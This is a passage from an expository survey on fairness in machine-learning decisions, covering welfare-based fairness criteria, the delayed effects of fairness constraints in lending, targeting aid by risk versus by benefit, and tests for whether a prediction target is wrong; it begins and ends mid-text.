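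Qualification can also change over time. In another of Blandin and Kash's examples, *prime* applicants have a 70% chance of repaying a first loan and an 80% chance of repaying a second. *Subprime* applicants have a 60% chance at first and a 70% chance later, and the lender requires a chance of at least two thirds. Minority applicants are twice as likely to be subprime as prime, and the proportions are reversed in the majority. A lender that never lends to subprime applicants treats everyone who qualifies at the first application alike, but it could have lent to subprime applicants later, which would have benefited both them and the lender. Once they count this possibility, everyone is qualified, and the lender's rule gives a good outcome to 34% of minority applicants and 66% of majority applicants.

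### Deriving the standard criteria from a theory of justice

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, show that the standard criteria already contain a view of welfare. Defining a fairness criterion in their framework requires choosing a utility function for the people affected, the groups to compare, a *claim differentiator* that determines who has an equal claim to benefit, and a *pattern of justice* that describes a fair distribution.

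Let $w_{dy}$ be the utility of a person who receives decision $d$ and has outcome $y$. For example, $w_{10}$ is the utility of a borrower who gets a loan and defaults. The standard criteria all require equal average utility across groups, but they differ in the values they assign to $w_{dy}$ and in who has a claim to equal utility.

| Criterion | Condition on the utilities | Who has a claim | Average utility in each group |
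|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $w_{11}=w_{10}\ne w_{01}=w_{00}$ | Everyone | $w_{00}+(w_{11}-w_{00})\Pr(D=1 \mid A)$ |
| Equal opportunity | $w_{11}\ne w_{01}$ | People with $Y=1$ | $w_{01}+(w_{11}-w_{01})\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=1, A)$ |
| Predictive parity | $w_{11}\ne w_{10}$ | People with $D=1$ | $w_{10}+(w_{11}-w_{10})\Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, A)$ |

If the utilities are the same in both groups, only the probability in the last column can differ, so equal average utility means equal selection rates, true positive rates or predictive values.

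The loan example has $w_{11}=1$, $w_{10}=-2$ and $w_{01}=w_{00}=0$. Demographic parity does not fit these utilities, because it requires a loan to be worth the same to people who repay and people who default. Equal opportunity fits only if people who would default have no claim to consideration. Predictive parity also fits, and here it means equal average gains among borrowers. But it would base a person's claim on having been approved, which is the decision in dispute.

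Equality is also only one possible pattern. *Maximin*, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, means choosing the rule under which the worst-off group does best. *Prioritarianism* means adding up the groups' utilities with extra weight on the worst-off group. *Sufficientarianism* requires only that every group reach some minimum. The next table applies these patterns to four ways of lending to groups a and b, with rejected applicants counted as 0.

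| Lending rule | Average gain per applicant, group a | Average gain per applicant, group b |
|---|---|---|
| Approve anyone with at least an 80% chance | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Approve the top 80% of each group | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| Approve the top 40% of each group | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Approve nobody | 0 | 0 |

Strict equality selects the last rule, the only one with no gap between the groups. Maximin selects the third, where group b gets 0.16. Prioritarianism selects the first, because the third rule halves group a's gain to add 0.02 to group b's. It would select the third only if group b's welfare counted for more than 14 times as much as group a's. A minimum of 0.1 for each group would permit either the first or the third.

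Approving everyone with at least a two-thirds chance of repaying would give welfare of 0.56 to group a and 0.16 to group b, and neither group would do better under any of the four rules. But the bank would lose money on every applicant whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and 80%. Much of the apparent conflict between the two groups is therefore a conflict between applicants and the bank.

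### When a fairness constraint lowers scores

The bank's threshold explains why a constraint meant to protect a group can hurt it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank that chooses the most profitable thresholds, either freely or under a fairness constraint. A repaid loan then raises the borrower's credit score, a default lowers it, and a rejection leaves it unchanged. The average change in group $j$'s score is

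$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

where $\pi_j(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$, $\tau_j(x)$ is the share of those people whom the bank approves, and $\Delta(x)$ is the expected change for a borrower with that score.

In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, the same two-to-one ratio as in the loan example. These figures give the following changes for the invented group b as the bank approves more people, starting with the safest.

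| Share of group b approved | Change in group b's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 80% | −12 |
| 100% | −37.5 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the *outcome curve*. It rises while the bank approves people who are likely enough to repay, then falls. Without a constraint, the bank approves only the top 20% of group b. If a constraint raises this share but keeps it below 44%, the group's average score rises by more than the +10.5 it gains without the constraint. Between 44% and about 65%, the average score still rises, but by less than without the constraint, which they call *relative harm*. At about 65% the average score doesn't change, and above that it falls, which they call *active harm*.

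The share of each group that the bank approves depends partly on the groups' relative sizes. If the bank approves 80% of each group instead of 60%, it earns 0.5 on each extra loan in group a and loses 2.5 on each extra loan in group b. This is profitable if group a is more than five times as large as group b. The smaller the disadvantaged group is, the less its defaults reduce the bank's profit. This table shows the most profitable way to satisfy each criterion.

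| Group b's share of all applicants | Demographic parity: approved in group b | Change in score | Equal opportunity: approved in group b | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | −12 | 80% | −12 |
| 12% | 80% | −12 | 60% | +4.5 |
| 30% | 40% | +12 | 40% | +12 |
| 60% | 20% | +10.5 | 20% | +10.5 |

In the last row, neither constraint changes anything for group b. The bank complies with demographic parity by cutting approvals in group a from 80% to 20%.

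At 12%, equal opportunity avoids the harm that demographic parity causes. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens under certain conditions, but they also find cases where the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 20% of that group have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance. A bank that approves only the first 20% reaches 82% of the group's repayers. If it reaches only 56% of repayers in the other group, the least expensive way to equalize these two rates may be to reject some of the disadvantaged group's safest applicants, who would have gained the most from a loan.

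Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003, with separate repayment rates for Black and white people. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black people, while equal opportunity and unconstrained lending raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither fairness constraint lowered the average, because the bank was so cautious that it did not lend too much even under demographic parity.

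They also prove that an unconstrained bank never lowers a group's average score if the bank is more cautious about lending than borrowers should be about borrowing, as in the loan example. The proof assumes the bank estimates repayment correctly. If the bank underestimates group b's chances of repaying and approves nobody, the group gains nothing, so any constraint that raises its approval rate to a level below 65% helps it. In this model, the case for a constraint is therefore stronger when the label is biased than when it is accurate.

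As an alternative, Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank maximise the disadvantaged group's average improvement directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, it would approve up to 40% of group b without having to reject anyone in group a. The method requires a good model of how loans change people's scores.

### When fairness later pays for itself

The bank's loss may shrink over time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a similar model to study what happens when the same people apply again. Suppose an applicant has a 78% chance of repaying, just below the bank's break-even point. The bank expects to lose 0.1 on the first loan. But if the applicant repays and their chance rises to 85%, the bank can expect to earn 0.25 on the next one. If the applicant defaults, the bank can refuse to lend again.

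Valdrighi and colleagues compare decision rules by their results after scores have changed. They assume that accepting people at the break-even point leaves them in a state that is better for the decision maker than rejecting them would. They prove that, for any rule that gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer rule then does at least as well for both the decision maker and the disadvantaged group, and better for one of them. This holds for a Rawlsian aim, which improves the position of the worst-off group and never reduces any group's acceptance rate. If the aim is equality, the result needs further conditions, because the decision maker may pursue equality by rejecting more people from the advantaged group.

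A decision maker can gain even when the people it accepted are worse off. For example, a lender whose loss function counts every wrong decision, including wrong rejections, can benefit when borrowers default, because their lower scores make them easier to classify next time.

For a related reason, a decision-maker can look better under equal opportunity by harming people. Suppose a hospital refuses treatment to patients who would have responded to it, and they deteriorate until treatment would no longer work. They then stop counting as wrongly rejected, so the hospital's true positive rate rises. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this can happen when rejection reduces people's qualifications by more than an unsuccessful acceptance does.

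### When both groups lose

Philosophers have long objected that equality can be achieved by *levelling down*, or making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that fairness constraints can make both groups worse off. They study support vector machines that must keep the gap between two groups below a tolerance $\epsilon$, and they measure a group's welfare by how many of its members receive a positive classification.

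Whenever a fairness constraint has a nonzero tolerance and affects the classifier, it can be tightened by some amount that leaves at least one group worse off and neither better off. Tightening can even reduce positive classifications in both groups. For example, loan approval rates might fall from 70% and 50% to 45% and 40%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, but each group gets fewer loans. Preferring the fairer classifier then violates the *Pareto principle*, which rules out choosing an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

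Hu and Chen's measure assumes that a positive decision is always a benefit. If it isn't, a drop in approvals might leave a group better off. Cutting approvals in the invented group b from 80% to 40% would count as a large loss by their measure, although it raises the group's average score change from −12 to +12.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues give a medical example in which both groups lose even when welfare depends on the consequences. A cancer drug cures everyone who takes it but gives some patients serious side effects. Over one year, a patient loses nothing if treated without side effects, 0.4 of a healthy year if untreated, and 0.8 if treated with side effects. The drug is therefore worth taking if the chance of avoiding side effects is at least 50%. The hospital uses this cut-off, and fewer minority patients reach it.

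To satisfy demographic parity, the hospital would have to treat minority patients below the cut-off, refuse majority patients above it, or both. A minority patient with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects would lose 0.48 on average with the drug and 0.4 without it. A majority patient with an 80% chance would lose 0.16 on average with the drug and 0.4 without it.

Predictive parity can exclude the people who would benefit most. Suppose every applicant in one group has an 85% chance of repaying a loan, while half of the other group have an 85% chance and half have a 95% chance. A bank that wants to lend to both groups can equalize the groups' repayment rates among borrowers only by rejecting everyone with a 95% chance. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), Baumann, Hannák and Heitz prove that the most profitable way to satisfy predictive parity is sometimes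 to reject one group's most promising members. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Baumann questions whether fairness constraints are appropriate when they make some subgroups significantly worse off.

### Objections to measuring welfare

Welfare is much harder to measure than repayment. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that a utility function is hard to define in practice, and small changes to it can reverse a conclusion. If a default lowers a borrower's welfare by 1 instead of 2, the average borrower in group b gains 0.2 instead of losing 0.2. The conclusion also depends on the welfare assigned to a rejection. If rejected applicants turn to a more expensive lender and lose 0.3, an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying is better off with the bank's loan, even if a default lowers welfare by 2.

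A single scale may also hide differences between people. Someone with savings may recover from a default that would leave someone else homeless, so a loan with the same chance of repayment could be good for one and bad for the other. Baumann and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's argument that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Their framework allows utilities to differ between groups, but this requires even more information. Groups can also have the same average welfare even when it is distributed very differently within each group.

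A decision maker often doesn't need exact utilities. In the loan example, group b loses on average whenever a default does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a repaid loan does good. People who disagree about whether the ratio is 2 or 5 can still agree that the rule is harmful. A sensitivity analysis can show which judgements would change the conclusion.

Organisations may be tempted to replace welfare with something easier to record, which brings back the original problem with labels. Liu and colleagues use credit scores to represent borrowers' well-being, but a score doesn't reflect what the loan paid for. A borrower who defaults after spending the money on urgent surgery may be better off, even though their lower score accurately measures their creditworthiness.

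Another objection concerns who chooses the utilities. A bank could claim that it rejects people for their own good, but an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying may want to take the risk. Blandin and Kash warn that using a badly chosen version of their framework may be worse than not using it, partly because it could give false confidence that a system is fair.

A fairness criterion that doesn't mention welfare still implies a choice about how much weight each person's welfare gets. A bank that adopts demographic parity acts as if a loan were worth the same to everyone. Hu and Chen prove more generally that any set of classifications is the best choice for a planner who gives certain weights to different people's welfare. If a planner is content with how two people share a resource, and one would gain half as much as the other from a little more of it, the planner must be giving twice the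 weight to the person who would gain less. Calculating these implied weights lets people argue about whether they are acceptable.

Blandin and Kash consider such disagreements an advantage of their approach, because it separates how a decision affects people from which distribution of those effects is fair. Two people might agree that defaults ruin lives but disagree about whether lenders owe anything to those who default. This reply is stronger where a legitimate body can settle the dispute. Hu and Chen think the welfare approach is especially useful when the planner is a government, since a government can justifiably compare one person's welfare with another's. A private bank has less authority to make such comparisons.

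Some people also think that fairness is not only about welfare. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, a distribution is just if people acquired what they have through just steps, whatever pattern results. Baumann and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover such theories and that it is unclear how a formal criterion could. Comparing groups' average welfare can also miss unequal treatment. A bank might reject some applicants because of their race and make up for it with generous loans to others of the same race. The groups could have equal average welfare, but the rejected applicants would still have a complaint.

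Baumann and colleagues reply that comparisons should cover only groups whose membership plausibly causes an unjust inequality, which makes a criterion less likely to respond to a coincidence. This doesn't help the rejected applicants. A decision maker could instead require equal treatment and compare welfare only among rules that meet this requirement. In the loan example, a cut-off of two thirds for everyone would meet it and still give group b more than the bank's own cut-off does. Equal treatment and welfare conflict when the best rule for a disadvantaged group needs a separate threshold, and Liu and colleagues note that such thresholds may also face legal challenges.

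## Do the people at highest risk gain most from being selected?

The benefit of a decision to someone depends on how much it changes their outcome. Most organisations that ration help predict how badly each person would do without it, rather than this change, and select the people with the worst predictions. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, call this *risk-based targeting* and give examples from humanitarian aid, homelessness services and schools. It is convenient because organisations can train a risk model on records that predate the programme, without running an experiment.

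The usual reason for selecting people by risk is that those at highest risk will benefit most. The care management programme also relies on this assumption. If it is false, even a perfectly accurate risk score trained on a perfect label can select the wrong people.

### One place, two patients

Suppose a programme that aims to prevent hospital stays has one place left.

| | Risk without the programme | Risk with the programme | Reduction |
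|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Second patient | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Risk-based targeting gives the place in the programme to the higher-risk patient. But the programme would prevent only 5 hospital stays among 100 patients like this one, compared with 30 among 100 patients like the lower-risk one. The higher-risk patient might have an advanced disease that a care coordinator can do little about, while the lower-risk patient might have just started insulin and need help managing it.

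Benefit is the risk $r(x)$ multiplied by the share of that risk that the programme removes, $k(x)$:

$$b(x) = r(x)\,k(x)$$

If $k$ is the same for everyone, ranking people by risk also ranks them by benefit. Medical researchers call this *risk magnification*. For example, a programme that removed a third of everyone's risk would reduce the first patient's risk by 0.30 and the second's by 0.17. In the table, $k$ is only 6% for the first patient but 60% for the second, so the second patient benefits more.

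Under another simple assumption, people in the middle gain most. Suppose a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing a form by 1.5. Someone with a 10% chance of filing goes up to 14%, someone with a 50% chance to 60%, and someone with a 90% chance to 93%. A risk model can't show which of these patterns is right, because it contains no information about the programme's effect.

### Why benefit is harder to learn than risk

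Let $Y(1)$ be a patient's outcome with the programme and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it, where 1 means a hospital stay. The benefit is $Y(0)-Y(1)$, but each patient reveals only one of the two outcomes. A hospital can check a risk prediction against what happened to a patient who did not enrol, but it can't check a prediction of benefit for any single patient. It has to compare groups of similar patients:

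$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0)-Y(1) \mid X=x] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid D=0, X=x] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid D=1, X=x]$$

The two sides are equal if enrolment was randomised. With ordinary records, the hospital has to assume there is no confounding, which would be false if, for instance, patients who accepted help were already recovering.

Trials also give much less precise estimates of benefit than of risk. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 similar patients, about half of whom will have a hospital stay. If none enrols, the standard error of their measured risk is about 1.6 percentage points. If a random 500 enrol, the standard error of the measured benefit is about 3.2 points, so a true benefit of 5 points could easily be measured as 2 or 8. It is even harder to tell which of two such groups benefits more, because both estimates contain errors. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with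 Auxiliary External Data* (2026) notes that researchers usually design trials to estimate the average effect, not the benefit to individual patients.

### When the people who seem neediest gain least

In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed two trials with over 53,000 community college students in New York. Students who had not yet renewed their application for federal financial aid received the college's usual emails, and some also received extra texts and emails. The extra reminders raised the share who renewed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

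The researchers used the 2017 trial to estimate what would happen if only half of the students could get the extra reminders.

| Who gets the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to renew without them | Less than a third |
| Students chosen at random | Half |
| Students with the largest effects, as estimated directly from their characteristics | 68% |
| Students with the largest effects, as estimated from their chance of renewing | About 75% |

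Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most was worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that a reminder is a weak intervention that works best on people who are already close to acting. Many of the students least likely to renew had probably dropped out, and reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled.

The method in the last row assumes that reminders multiply every student's odds of renewing by the same factor, so it favours students with intermediate chances of renewing. It did better than the more flexible method because Athey and colleagues could estimate the chance of renewing accurately, while direct estimates of the reminders' effects were noisy. A risk prediction can therefore help estimate benefit even when selecting the people at highest risk is a mistake.

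*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) examines a charity's cash transfers in rural Kenya. The researchers had data on 4,749 eligible households, and the charity had randomized which households received money and when. They predicted each household's consumption without a transfer and how much a transfer would raise it. The half predicted to be poorest without a transfer consumed 45% less per person than the half predicted to gain most, but the transfer raised consumption by 64% more in the latter half.

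Household size was the best predictor of both how much a household would consume without the transfer and how much it would gain from it. Both were higher for larger households. Households that had recently applied for a loan also tended to gain more, perhaps because they had a use for money they couldn't borrow.

The result depended on the method and the outcome. Ordinary regression greatly overestimated how much the poor households it selected would gain. This can happen by chance. If a few poor households without a transfer had a bad year, a model will underestimate what similar households consume without help and so overestimate the transfer's effect on them. On an index of food security, poorer households seemed to gain more, but Haushofer and colleagues attribute this partly to the index, which seems to measure food per person although every household got the same amount of money. They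 also cite a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no evidence of a conflict between helping the poorest and helping those who gain most.

### Evidence in favour of selecting by risk

Medical trials support risk-based selection more often. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that used data from 162 randomised trials to find out which patients benefited most. In 23 analyses, researchers grouped patients by predicted risk and reported that the effect of treatment differed between the groups. In 18 of these, patients at higher risk benefited more. In three, only patients at middling risk benefited, and in two, only those at lowest risk did.

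Selby and colleagues judged 87% of these claims credible, compared with 32% of claims from analyses that estimated benefit directly from patients' characteristics. The scoring favoured risk-based analyses because it gave more credit for testing few factors and for having earlier evidence about them. But direct estimates were also less stable. For example, only one of two reports that used the same trial of stroke-prevention drugs found that benefit varied between patients.

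Sharma and Wilder compared selecting people by risk with selecting them by predicted benefit, using five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. People at higher risk tended to benefit more in every trial except job training, but benefits varied widely among people with the same risk. Selecting by risk tended to do better than selecting at random, although the difference was within the margin of error. The school trial was the only one in which selecting by predicted benefit was clearly better than selecting by risk. In the India and sore throat trials, selecting by risk did at least as well.

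To simulate a policymaker who could predict benefit accurately, Sharma and Wilder then ranked people using estimates that included their actual outcomes. Selecting by benefit now did better in all five trials. No real policymaker could do this, and the simulation probably exaggerates the advantage because it counts some of the luck in people's outcomes as benefit. They conclude that the main obstacle to selecting by benefit is a lack of data good enough to predict it.

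### A direct comparison in care management

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a working programme. The study followed 9,266 adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, whose predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay was in the top 30%. Every clinic ranked patients by this risk until September 2024, when some began ranking them by how much the programme was expected to reduce their visits.

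The top thirds of the two rankings had only 20.4% of patients in common. Ranking by risk favoured patients with several chronic conditions and many past visits. Ranking by benefit favoured patients with newer diagnoses, and those whose insurer had refused to pay for a medicine or who had recently lost access to food.

Clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months than the 187.5 expected without the switch, a reduction of about half. This is surprisingly large, because only 31% of the patients completed a meeting or call with the programme. The estimated reduction among those patients was 208.4 visits, which would account for about 64 of the 92.4. The rest would have to come from patients the programme never engaged, so other differences between the clinics may have contributed. The clinics were not randomised, and all but one of the researchers work for the company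 that runs the programme.

Predicting benefit still requires a good label. Sheth and colleagues measured benefit using hospital and emergency visits, but a patient can make fewer visits because of better health or worse access to care.

An organisation also has to act on the predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on students. It also describes a trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended job programmes based on their estimated effect on each jobseeker.

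### Fairness among people whom a decision affects alike

If selection should go to people who would benefit, equal opportunity could require that those people have the same chance of selection in every group. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a broader criterion. They sort people into types by both possible outcomes, $R = (Y(1), Y(0))$. *Principal fairness* requires that within each type, the decision doesn't depend on the group:

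$$\Pr(D=1 \mid R, A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid R)$$

Imai and Jiang illustrate their criterion with the same four types as the example Blandin and Kash adapted. Here the judge detains or releases 500 people in each of two groups.

| Type | Offends if detained | Offends if released | Share detained in each group | People in group a | People in group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 80% | 150 | 100 |
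| Preventable | No | Yes | 50% | 140 | 160 |
| Backlash | Yes | No | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| Safe | No | No | 20% | 150 | 200 |

Principal fairness holds, but demographic parity, predictive parity and equalized odds all fail. For example, the judge detained 60% of the people in group a who went on to offend, compared with 50% in group b, because a larger share of the offenders in group a were dangerous. If the types were equally common in both groups, principal fairness would imply all three criteria.

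A fairness criterion based on risk would disagree with principal fairness even if risk were measured perfectly. Among people who would offend if released, the judge detained 66% in group a and 62% in group b. A criterion based on risk treats all these people alike because they would all offend without detention. Principal fairness separates out the preventable cases, who are the only ones detention stops from offending.

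Principal fairness doesn't require a judge to detain the people whose crimes detention would prevent. A judge who detained every backlash case and nobody else would satisfy it while causing crimes and preventing none. A decision maker therefore needs a separate objective.

### What data can show about who benefits

Nobody can observe a person's type, but Imai and Jiang show that, under two assumptions, we can estimate from data how common each type is. The data must include everything that influenced the decision, and the decision must never cause the outcome it is meant to prevent. The second assumption, *monotonicity*, rules out backlash cases.

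In the care programme, let $m_0$ be the share of a group who would have a hospital stay if nobody enrolled, $m_1$ the share if everyone did, and $q$ the actual share under the current selection rule. Then $m_0-m_1$ is the share who would benefit. Each stay that the programme prevents belongs to someone who would benefit and was selected, so the rule selects this fraction of them:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid \text{would benefit}) = \frac{m_0-q}{m_0-m_1}$$

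Suppose $m_0$, $m_1$ and $q$ are 40%, 25% and 34% in one group, and 30%, 20% and 24% in another. Then the rule selects 40% of the people who would benefit in the first group and 60% in the second, so it violates principal fairness.

Without monotonicity, the answer is much less certain. If enrolment lowers the rate of hospital stays from 40% to 25%, it may have helped 15% of people and harmed nobody, or helped 25% and harmed 10%. Even a trial of unlimited size can't distinguish these cases, because it never shows the same person's outcome both with and without enrolment.

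An experiment can still test whether a tool makes decisions fairer. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how to compare the gap between groups within each type when judges receive a pretrial risk score with the gap when they don't.

### The case for helping the worst off anyway

Even if the first patient in the opening example gains less, there are reasons to give that patient the place. A prioritarian may value a small improvement for someone in a desperate position more than a larger one for someone better off. Some people also think that need itself creates a claim to help, whatever the size of the gain. A small gain can also result from disadvantage. Haushofer and colleagues point out that the barriers that keep the poorest households from using money productively may be part of why they are poor. Selecting by benefit would then exclude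 people because of the disadvantage the programme is meant to address.

Suppose a reduction in the first patient's risk counts $w$ times as much as an equal reduction in the second's. The first patient should get the place if

$$0.05\,w > 0.30$$

or if $w$ is more than 6. A better study might find that the first patient's risk would fall by 0.10, and $w$ would then have to be only more than 3. But no study of outcomes can show what $w$ should be. Two doctors could agree on all four risks in the table and still disagree about who should get the place.

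When Sharma and Wilder simulated accurate predictions of benefit, a policymaker usually had to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th for selection by risk to do better than selection by predicted benefit. For the Kenyan transfers, Haushofer and colleagues' published version (2025) concludes that selecting only by poverty is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". In data from a US job-training trial, *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) finds only a weak link between people's estimated gains and what they would earn without training, so a planner especially concerned about the lowest earners would choose almost the same people as one who wanted the largest total gain.

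An organisation can also combine the two aims. The clinics in Washington ranked patients by benefit only among the 30% at highest risk. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to the households that gain most from it while using other programmes to remove the barriers that hold back the poorest.

Even if a programme gives priority to the worst off, whoever runs it still needs to know whether it helps those people. In trials of high-dose heparin for patients hospitalised with COVID-19, which Selby and colleagues include in their review, lower-risk patients benefited but the 30% at highest risk appeared to be harmed. Giving more weight to the welfare of the highest-risk patients would strengthen the case against treating them.

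## How can a wrong target be detected and repaired when the true outcome is unseen?

Somebody has to choose the outcome a programme measures, whether it selects people by risk or by benefit. If nobody recorded the outcome that matters, an organisation can't compare the label with it. The organisation can still compare the label with other evidence, and sometimes it knows enough about the label's errors to correct for them.

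### Other outcomes and second opinions

The easiest check is to test a score's calibration across groups on several outcomes that the organisation already records, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Suppose an employer's model predicts managers' reviews of sales staff. Women and men with the same score get equally good reviews, but the women keep more of their customers and have fewer returned orders. This suggests that the reviews underrate the women but doesn't prove it, because managers may have given them easier customers.

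If the label is a human judgement, the organisation can ask better-qualified people to judge a sample of cases again. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe their team's approach at Facebook in *Fairness On The Ground*. In their example, labellers decide whether posts break a written policy on bullying, and a model learns from their answers. A policy expert also judges some of the posts, and the team treats the expert's answers as correct.

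The team could then compare the labellers' error rates across groups of users, but easy cases would distort the comparison. Nobody mistakes "Happy birthday!" for bullying, so a group that posts more birthday greetings will have a lower false positive rate however labellers treat its borderline posts. Bakalar and colleagues instead use *signal detection theory*, a model from psychology. It assumes that each post gives the labeller some amount of evidence of a violation, and that the labeller flags the post if the evidence exceeds a threshold $t$. The evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 for harmless posts and mean $d'$ for violating ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The error rates then determine both numbers:

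$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}) \qquad d' = t - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. If a share $v$ of the group's posts are violations, the chance that a post exactly at the threshold is a violation is

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-v}{v}\exp\left(-td'+d'^2/2\right)}$$

If mistakes are equally serious in both groups, labellers should require the same chance of a violation before removing a post from either group. Suppose they wrongly flag 10% of harmless posts and miss 20% of violations in each group, but half of group a's posts are violations and only a tenth of group b's are. The error rates are equal, yet labellers remove a post from group b when it has as little as a 15% chance of being a violation, while the minimum for group a is 61%.

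People could disagree about whether this is bias. Labellers apply the same threshold, $t = 1.28$, to both groups, so they require the same evidence from everyone. The two chances differ only because violations are more common in group a. Someone who thinks labellers should ignore a group's record would see nothing to correct.

The model also fits badly if posts fall into three types, such as obviously harmless, obviously violating and ambiguous. A low $d'$ may mean either that the posts are hard to judge or that labellers are careless with one group. When Bakalar and colleagues find a problem, they prefer to revise the guidelines or change how labellers work rather than add a fairness constraint to the model. Experts can't reveal a fault in the policy itself because they apply the same policy.

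### A test for predicting the wrong thing

A model trained on past hiring decisions may be better at predicting an applicant's sex than their performance. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a statistical test for this kind of failure. *Discriminant validity* means that a measure doesn't capture something it was not meant to capture. Some correlation with sex may be harmless, so the test asks whether the score predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts sex. It has four steps:

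1. The analyst chooses one or more *permissible* outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the target, and an *impermissible* one that the score should not be predicting.
2. Using data set aside for this purpose, the analyst fits a curve that converts the score into a probability, separately for each outcome.
3. On new data, the analyst calculates a *loss* for each person and outcome, which is larger the further the probability was from what happened.
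4. The analyst tests the hypothesis that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one.

With one permissible outcome, the hypothesis is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{impermissible}}] \le \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{permissible}}]$$

The second step matters because a score can contain information that isn't apparent from its raw values. Suppose women all score below 0.5 on a model of job performance and men all score above it. The score would be on the wrong side of 0.5 for everyone if it were read directly as the probability of being a woman, but after conversion it identifies women perfectly.

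If the analyst rejects the hypothesis, the model passes. The test limits the chance of a false pass, usually to 5%. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the score may predict the impermissible outcome or the sample may be too small to show that it doesn't. Coston recommends collecting more data first, then reconsidering the prediction target, and warns against adjusting the model until it passes.

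With several permissible outcomes, the analyst ranks the losses for each person and tests whether the impermissible outcome ranks worse than chance would predict. A pass is then weaker evidence of discriminant validity, which Coston defines as predicting every permissible outcome better than the impermissible one. For example, if a score predicts race less accurately than two permissible outcomes but more accurately than a third, race can rank third out of four for everybody, and the score will pass without meeting that definition.

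Coston tried the test on a model that uses law school applicants' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three permissible outcomes for 45.7% of people and better than all three for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91%. A version trained to hide race from a second model also failed, although both versions would have passed without the conversion step.

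The result for race is partly due to uneven group sizes. About 93% of the people in the data are white, so predicting a 93% chance of being white for everyone gives an average log loss of about 0.25. Predicting 50% for an outcome that half the people have, such as above-median grades, gives 0.69. A score with no information would therefore appear to predict race better than above-median grades. Coston's conversion step is supposed to remove the effect of different base rates, but it doesn't remove this one. The model also failed for high family income, which only about 8% of applicants had, even though its AUC for income was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

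The evidence of a problem is better for race. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 to 0.76 for the permissible outcomes, and AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is.

Coston also tested COMPAS, with rearrest as the permissible outcome. The tool did not pass when the impermissible outcome was being under 25. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.70 for rearrest and 0.69 for age, and the result may again reflect base rates, since fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25. For race, COMPAS narrowly missed passing, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025, though a table in the paper's appendix lists the same comparison as a pass. Even a clear pass would not show that COMPAS predicts crime, because the test assumes that rearrest is an acceptable proxy. The data also leave out defendants whom judges never released.

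### Leaving out a feature

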